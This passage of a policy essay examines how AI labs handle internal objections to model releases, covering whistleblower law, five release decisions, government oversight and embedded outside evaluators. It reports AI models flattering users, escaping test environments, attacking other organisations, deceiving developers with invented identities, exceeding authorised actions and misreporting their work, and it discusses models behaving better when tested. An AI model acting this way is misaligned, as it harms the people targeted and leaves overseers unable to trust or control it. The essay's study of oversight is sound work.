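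Companies that do not sign the Code have to show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

None of the three sets of rules requires anyone inside the company to argue against a release. Under SB 53, a developer must describe its internal governance and how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively itself. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, which gives at least one public body some information before a launch. The EU Code asks companies to name people responsible for managing risks, overseeing them and checking that the process works. It treats the freedom to challenge decisions as one sign of a healthy attitude to risk. A lab could meet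 all these requirements without answering any dissent in writing.

Stronger rules on outside assessment have some support in the industry. In September 2026 OpenAI backed two California bills, one to build a system of independent safety assessment and the other to set standards for AI auditors. The second could matter more than it sounds, because a required review is little use unless someone specifies what the reviewer has to do, as QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod showed.

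### Who can report a danger, and to whom?

Employees often see a problem first, and they may lose their jobs for reporting it. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish certain employees for reporting that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The employee needs reasonable cause for the belief but doesn't have to be right. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give each person who reports a problem monthly updates on the company's response, and inform their directors and officers of reports at least once a quarter.

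SB 53's special protection leaves out many of the people who might object to Heron. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who happens to read the logs of a strange test run may not qualify, although California's general law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or violation. SB 53 covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's own managers and colleagues with the authority to investigate, but not reports to journalists or outside safety organisations.

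European law protects a wider range of people, including contractors and job applicants. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. New York's RAISE Act has no special protection for whistleblowers, so people there rely on the state's ordinary labour law, which covers reports of substantial dangers to public health or safety.

Anthropic's internal procedure resembles California's in some ways. Employees can report suspected violations of its policy anonymously or by name. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect those who report from retaliation and tell the board about reports every quarter. If it confirms a violation involving a serious safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. It promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. In February 2026 it added a way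 to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help people who would hesitate to accuse a colleague.

This protects someone who thinks that Anthropic broke its rules. Suppose an engineer instead believes that the company followed every rule and still reached the wrong conclusion about Heron. She has no violation to report, but she can comment on the next Risk Report, months later, or try to persuade her managers. NASA's dissent procedure covers this case because it applies to any decision that someone thinks is wrong. A lab could easily add a similar procedure, with a form, a deadline for a written answer, and the right to send both to the board.

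Recent complaints about OpenAI suggest that written channels are not enough. The Straits Times reports that the company ignored two employees who warned executives about security months before its models attacked other organisations (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). The News International reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned in the autumn and blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule (*OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

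Unclear rules can also silence people. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had helped to lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's oversight bodies that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The three denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the rules on working with outsiders as they stood at the time, when OpenAI was still writing some of them. This is only their side of the dispute. But if employees believe they can be fired for behaviour the company accepted a month earlier, some will keep their doubts to themselves, whoever was right about the dismissals.

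Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how its staff may work with independent safety organisations. California's law would not settle whether an engineer may show Heron's logs to an outside evaluator on the Tuesday before launch, so her company's rules have to cover this. If she guesses wrong, a court might eventually side with her, but long after the launch.

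## What happened when AI releases met objections?

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed enough about five decisions between April 2025 and November 2026 to give a partial picture of what happens to objections in practice, not just under the labs' rules. In all five, the company made the decision itself.

### Testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Before launch, the company ran automated tests and safety checks, and had experienced staff talk to the model. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

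OpenAI's update did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy as the fault. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had discussed this risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process included no test for it.

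OpenAI chose the numbers over the testers' impressions and launched. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

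The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let its automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. The A/B test was an especially poor reason to overrule them, because users will probably like a model that flatters them. If one update in ten were sycophantic, and users liked 90% of sycophantic updates and 70% of sound ones, a good A/B result would raise the chance that an update was sycophantic from 10% to 12.5%. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks contributed to the problem, so the A/B test had the same bias as the training.

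The testers' objection was still weak. "It feels off" gives a manager little to investigate, and OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine.

Afterwards, OpenAI changed how it approves launches. It promised to block launches over hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the evidence was only people's impressions and the A/B test looked good. Until then, it had used its deception tests mainly to track progress. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

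### Claude Mythos Preview and its first customers

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them.

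The known objection came from within Anthropic and was based on what Mythos could do. It changed who could use the model and when. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

The Next Web lists the withholding of Mythos and its later release among the contradictions in Anthropic's year. This is a little unfair, since the public got a version with more protection and defenders had a head start. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months. Only two months separated the restricted release from the launch of Fable 5, so the length of the delay depends on the start and end dates used. Either way, Anthropic gave up some months of wider sales of its strongest model.

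Restricting customers' access does not reduce the risks of internal use, so the April decision is poor evidence of how Anthropic decides what its own employees may use.

### Astra and the threshold OpenAI could not rule out

OpenAI's next case began with a test result. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a goal.

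In early August 2026, OpenAI spent a few days evaluating Astra. On the night of August 6, it concluded, based on the results and experts' assessments, that it could not rule out the Critical level. The next day it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's framework had already committed it to pausing development at that threshold, according to Fortune (2026).

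The effect of this threshold is hard to separate from that of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters whenever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In August it told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, but in September it said it had made the two-week pause after the incident to harden its systems.

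The new controls delayed research and required a lot of engineering. OpenAI called this a "great cost". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models used. Some Astra work stayed on hold until engineers could move it to safer systems, and they moved safety research first. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

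The pause left little doubt that OpenAI would release Astra. By August 10 the company was saying that it would eventually do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). On August 28 it restarted the large training run for future versions of the model. On September 1 it confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and had combined several flaws to take full control of an operating system. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. In one set of tests, Astra now refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra that month and planned to limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

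Reaching the highest danger level changed how and when OpenAI released Astra, but not whether it did, which is how the framework is supposed to work.

A threshold also gives no protection against models that fall below it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* asks whether OpenAI acted too late, because its agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, so the models that did the damage had not been rated Critical.

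OpenAI had used what it learned from that attack to build a test. The test gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests in one setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet, meaning the one that best followed people's intentions.

On September 28, after the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real, according to Jackson (2026), *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

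Both results can be right, because the tests put the model in different situations. OpenAI had checked whether Astra would repeat something like the Hugging Face attack, while the institute watched how it treated people who maintain public software. The institute's findings would have helped whoever approved the launch more if they had arrived a month earlier.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, dropped days before its launch month

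On the day the institute reported, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what people had authorised and one of how it reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, gives Jain's explanation).

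*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that GPT-6.1 was supposed to be better at working without human help. An assistant that works alone for longer has more chances to exceed its instructions, and its user has to rely more on the assistant's account of what it did. The improvement OpenAI wanted to sell therefore made exceeding instructions and lying more serious faults.

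The objection came late, and stopping was embarrassing because OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. But the company did not have to throw away the whole model. Jackson reports that it would build later versions on the same base model. OpenAI had released a successor by mid-November, when Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, so the delay was probably a matter of weeks.

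OpenAI promised in May 2025 to let evidence of deception block a launch, and nearly seventeen months later such evidence apparently did block one. The earlier failure may have made this decision easier, but nobody outside the company can tell how much it contributed because so much else had happened by then, including the attack on Hugging Face.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is convenient, but it sets a low standard if the predecessor behaves badly. A rule that Heron must behave at least as well as the model already on sale would have this weakness. The UK institute's report suggested that GPT-6 Astra behaved worse in some situations than OpenAI's own tests had shown.

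### Anthropic delays a model that does not exist yet

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 concerned the earliest of the five stages. In an essay on November 30, Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to Lotz, Amodei said that no actual or suspected incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving model capabilities to safety projects.

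As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. This is meant as a small first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The wait also gives staff time to raise doubts before the model is used in that research.

No rule required the delay. It rested on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders, who were free to reverse it. Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but it dropped that commitment in February. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make one necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months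 later, Anthropic decided that its standards were not high enough for the next generation.

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models how fast AI might develop, looked instead at how the delay affects when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it pushes that date back by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think their model makes this slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

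They expect more from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept this policy throughout the period when AI is rapidly accelerating its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two estimates aren't independent. Both assume that researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

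The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he objects that the 14-day offer is like slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver ought to stop.

Anthropic's main stated purpose for the six-week delay was to protect the model better. A lab that needs six weeks to improve its security should take them before the training run, when there are no weights to steal. The value of the delay depends on whether security and alignment are better in January, and these estimates of when dangerous capabilities will arrive can't measure that.

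Some people doubted there was much of a delay. One reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another pointed to the transfer of researchers, which is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. A third expected that an insider would expose the pause if it were fake.

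### Did early or late objections change more?

The table sets out the five cases.

| Case | When the objection came | What it rested on | What changed | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Just before launch | Some testers' impressions | Nothing until after launch, then a rollback and new launch rules | Days of bad behaviour in a product with 500 million weekly users |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Before general release | A jump in hacking ability | Selected organisations got it first | Months of wider sales |
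| Astra | During development | A threshold OpenAI could not rule out | Stricter controls and limited access, then release | Delayed research, and about 20% more computing for monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shortly before launch | Worse results than its predecessor's | OpenAI dropped the release | Embarrassment and probably some weeks' delay |
| Anthropic's next model | Before pre-training | Leaders' judgement | A later start and a 14-day wait | At least six weeks, and over 100 people's time |

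The timing of an objection does not reliably predict its effect in these cases. The objection to GPT-6.1 Astra was one of the latest and had the most drastic effect, since it stopped a release. The objection to the GPT-4o update came at about the same stage but did not stop the update. Anthropic's early decision changed a schedule and the work of many people, but nobody will ever see any flaw it prevents, which makes early objections look less effective than they are.

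The difference between the two late objections seems to be who objected and what evidence they had. The GPT-4o testers had an impression that conflicted with the numbers, and they had no power to stop the launch. With GPT-6.1, the numbers supported the objection, and the head of safety systems defended it in public. Anthropic delayed its training run without citing any single number, but the people who made that judgement already had the authority to act on it. An employee without authority probably needs a measurement or an agreed limit much more than a chief executive does.

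OpenAI's threshold led it to pause within a day of reaching its conclusion about Astra, when people might otherwise have argued for weeks. But the threshold could not settle whether the new safeguards were good enough, so people still had to judge that. OpenAI said it stopped GPT-6.1 because of poor alignment results, and did not say that the model had reached a new level of danger, so a lab that checked only for dangerous abilities could have released it.

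Five cases from two companies are too few to establish a rule. The 2025 objection failed and the 2026 ones succeeded, perhaps as much because of a frightening summer as because of anything about the objections.

### Objections that stay inside

The cases are also a biased sample, because companies choose most of what the public learns about their release decisions. A company has good reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety, but little reason to disclose that managers overruled an engineer's objection and launched anyway. Outsiders know about the GPT-4o testers because the update failed in front of hundreds of millions of people and OpenAI then published an unusually frank account.

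Suppose employees raise 100 serious objections, and their leaders act on 20 and overrule 80. The companies announce 10 of the 20 that leaders acted on. The public hears about roughly 4 of the 80 that were overruled, usually because something went wrong. An outsider then knows of 14 objections and sees that leaders acted on 10 of them, or 71%, when the true figure is 20%.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some employees wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees said they feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic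 replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back even when that costs money.

People who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues, so her sources may make these views seem more common than they are. But there is probably a bias in the other direction too, because employees who fear for their jobs will say nothing, and OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers the month before.

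More documents won't necessarily fix this. Anthropic's published reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei wrote in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026), who grades companies' disclosures, took this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. A lab could publish how many formal objections it received, acted on and overruled each year without revealing technical secrets. Outsiders could then at least tell whether the cases they had heard about were typical.

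The missing cases also include objections that were wrong. If testers had worried about ten other updates that turned out to be harmless, OpenAI's decision to launch the GPT-4o update would look more reasonable. Without those cases, outsiders can't tell whether the labs listen to dissenters too little or too much, although the financial incentives suggest too little.

### Should a company make this decision alone?

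Jackson thought OpenAI was probably right to drop GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to decide. A company earns money from having the best model on sale, so the public was relying on OpenAI to act against its own interest. OpenAI had also repeatedly failed to contain its models, and according to Jackson, it took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had got into government medical data. Even if OpenAI keeps making good decisions, a competitor may not.

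Dave Karpf makes a similar case against Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts Amodei's warning that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's own company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. On this view, even a sincere chief executive is the wrong person to set the pace.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The users who threatened to leave OpenAI in September were a small example of that pressure. The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace the whole field. A rule that applied to every lab would at least reduce the advantage rivals gain when one lab is cautious.

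Amodei also warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). His November essay proposes that the government should be able to block training, internal use and public releases that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. This would cover the kind of harm that OpenAI's models did before release.

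In an earlier round of this argument, the investor David Sacks replied that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the American driving licence offices notorious for their queues. He thought that making models wait for approval would hobble the country's technology industry. Fortune (2026) answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Whether there is a queue depends largely on staffing. If labs submit 20 models a year and a team of examiners needs a month for each, one team can examine only 12 a year and falls further and further behind, while two teams can examine 24. The harder problem is finding examiners who understand the models well enough, because the labs want to hire the same people.

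Governments can also decide badly. Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure these risks, so a regulator would have to make contested judgements, and officials might make them for political reasons. Officials also have their own disputes with the labs. Earlier in 2026, for example, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland and his colleagues doubt that any procedure can avoid contested judgements at present, and they see many serious problems with the power to block releases. They still support it because they think trusting companies to weigh public risks against their own benefits would be worse.

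One reader replied to Jackson that only the company that made a model can decide not to release it. That is partly right, because OpenAI could still drop a model it distrusted if a government had the power to refuse releases. The proposal would take away only the company's power to release a model when a regulator objects. The company might then become less careful, assuming the regulator will catch whatever it misses.

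An American regulator could not stop a lab in China. Amodei thinks the best Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and he concludes that the United States can slow down somewhat but should not stop. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an agreement with China. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

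## Can outside reviewers work inside a lab and stay independent?

A government examiner would be an outsider imposed on the release decision. Some labs have started to try admitting embedded evaluators from other organisations instead. Unlike a devil's advocate drawn from Heron's team, an embedded evaluator can argue for what she believes, and her promotion does not depend on the project manager's opinion of her. But she relies on the lab for nearly all her information.

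### What an evaluator sees from inside

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, has argued for embedding outside evaluators in labs. Tests of a finished model come too late to catch something like the Hugging Face break-in, and Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on the lab as much as on the model. Someone who receives only a finished model can't tell whether the company's monitors cover all its internal use of the model, or how its staff react when a monitor flags something worrying. A capable model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

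Suppose Heron started hiding its mistakes in the fifth month of training, after its developers changed how they rewarded it. An outsider who tests Heron in launch week might see nothing wrong. An embedded evaluator could compare the checkpoints from months four and six, look at what the new reward encouraged, and find out whether anyone had noticed and how they responded. Apollo Research calls this a training-run assessment and wants third parties to do it routinely.

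A lab can also do more with criticism that comes early. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of a model called gpt-oss and wanted to estimate the worst harm someone could do by retraining it. It asked outside experts to criticise its method over several weeks, while it could still change the experiments, and their advice led it to do so. The experts had no veto, but according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave written reasons for rejecting the others. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of its own AI agents after METR tested the monitoring and reported its weaknesses in a review published in October 2026.

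### What the labs promised in September 2026

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on September 12, after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed much of the field. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the labs' decisions.

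Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI set out what it wanted assessors to do. They would examine its safety cases from training to release, checking whether the evidence held up and whether staff had kept to the conditions. They would also test whether its safeguards could withstand attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that labs would get time to fix problems before anyone published them and could ask for redactions.

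Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and in November METR published a report on how far the company is using AI to speed up its own model development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the concern this report raised about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds its own successors. The public has therefore already learned something important from outsiders' work at Anthropic, but one report can't establish that evaluators there see what an employee sees. The outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports is a separate arrangement.

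OpenAI announced on November 16 that it had signed agreements with four organisations. It presented the pilot as fulfilling commitments it had made under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge. He still thought the four were good choices and was glad that OpenAI was doing this voluntarily.

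### The four groups in OpenAI's pilot

The organisations in the table each have a different job. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model.

| Organisation | What it examines | Staff, time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
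| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including what the company's tests missed | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run, within which METR sets its own priorities |
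| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Interpretability researchers who work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the questions behind the four claims that Apollo's team has to assess: whether training encourages a model to subvert its developers' controls, whether tests can provoke it into doing so, whether it has done so during internal use, and whether its reasoning would reveal this. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring again.

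Unlike the others, Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's staff, who will use them to improve their models, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Turning down that much money shows some independence, but if Goodfire might still sell itself to OpenAI one day, it has a reason to stay friendly.

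### The terms on access, staff and publication

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions for working inside a lab. Transluce's staff may read the models' raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), selected internal tests, many transcripts of earlier runs, and safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. OpenAI also approves each staff member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

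If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce may also approach the committee directly.

Conversations with employees are more restricted. NPR reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team may talk to. If anyone else contacts the team, it has to bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantial. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

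These rules would discourage an engineer who has doubts about Heron's monitoring and wants to show an evaluator her logs. If she is not on the approved list, the evaluator has to tell the company before discussing the logs with her. This protects OpenAI's secrets, but it also gives her managers a good idea of who has been complaining.

The assessors differ on payment. Transluce is accepting none from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and desks. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market rate because it believes evaluators should earn a living as other auditors do. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the organization refuses any payment that depends on the result, accepts no unrelated grants or investments from the companies it evaluates, and removes staff from evaluations of companies in which they have a financial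 interest. OpenAI's 2025 terms also ruled out payment that depended on results.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which are minimum waits before someone moves between an assessor and the company it assesses. These waits are meant to keep people from judging an employer they are about to join or have just left.

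OpenAI's publication terms for outside testers have improved. In 2025, testers needed the company's written approval before they published. Now Transluce has editorial control over its report, though OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material. Apollo's terms do not allow OpenAI to request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and one on its other questions.

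Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the safety committee receives its complete findings. If its staff found that an unreleased model lied constantly, they could not tell the public until OpenAI released it, and might never be able to if OpenAI kept it internal. This is a serious gap because examining internal use was one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

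None of the four has announced a right to delay a release. An assessor who finds something alarming can take it to the safety committee and hope that the committee acts. Transluce's six weeks will end around mid-January, and OpenAI won't have to wait for the report if it launches a model before then.

### Does the access match the pledge?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scope was very narrow and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to staff. None could read the company's Slack, where employees discuss their work. She thought interviews were important because employees "help you find your blind spots".

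An outside reviewer can request a document only if she knows or guesses that it exists. If Heron's engineers spent a week on Slack arguing about a strange test run, a reviewer who could read the conversation would know to ask for the logs, while one who had to submit requests might never think of it.

The dispute escalated in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment to be "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. He was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence the decision while the two organisations were still talking. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes a memo in which Nightingale judged the access too limited to assess the claims Apollo had taken on.

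How much a clean result reveals depends on what the evaluator was allowed to examine. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Heron would work against its developers, and that the evidence would appear in only one of four places, each equally likely: its training, its tests, its use inside the lab or its written reasoning. An evaluator who looks in the right place finds the evidence 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If she examines all four and finds nothing, the chance that Heron is disloyal falls to about 5%. If the lab lets her examine only one and she finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 17%. In both cases, the lab could announce that an independent evaluator had found no sign of a problem.

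That is why Apollo insisted on "meta-transparency", its term for being able to explain the conditions and limits of its work. It used this freedom even before the December dispute, when it said the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

OpenAI has some reasonable replies. It told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they can use a set procedure to get official statements about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who runs OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Each outsider with full access also adds to the risk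 of a leak or theft, so a lab might sensibly start by limiting access.

But "employee-like" was Altman's own description, and he didn't say it would take several pilots to get there. OpenAI has also argued against government oversight, partly on the grounds that officials lack the expertise and outside groups like Apollo can do the checking. The more OpenAI relies on that argument, the harder it is to defend limiting what Apollo can see.

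### Three dismissals and a question about METR

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

The first reports said that three safety researchers fired by OpenAI had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*). OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. It later told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give specific reasons or connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

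Korbak gave a different account, saying the company told him orally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Jasmine Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for reading an executive's email. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues say that the executive had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

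Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, which required talking to outsiders. The letter says he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from what he shared, and understood that senior people supported the work.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say who is right, because the company has not published its evidence and the three have good reason to describe their own conduct favorably. An employer has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and a safety researcher can break a confidentiality rule as easily as anyone else. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observes that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, and this applies to the dismissals too.

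People also disagree about how the dismissals will affect others. Wang thinks the message to her former colleagues is that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the episode shows the danger of leaving labs to regulate themselves, though he helps AI whistleblowers for a living, so he would be likely to see it that way. If the three broke clear rules, their colleagues have less to fear, but only if those colleagues know which rules.

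Fear could damage embedded evaluation more than a missing Slack account. METR or Apollo can have the right to interview someone and still learn little if that person is afraid of them. The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or limit what auditors could see. OpenAI has not ended that work, and it signed a new agreement with METR the following month. Apollo and OpenAI are now arguing about whether OpenAI has limited what auditors see.

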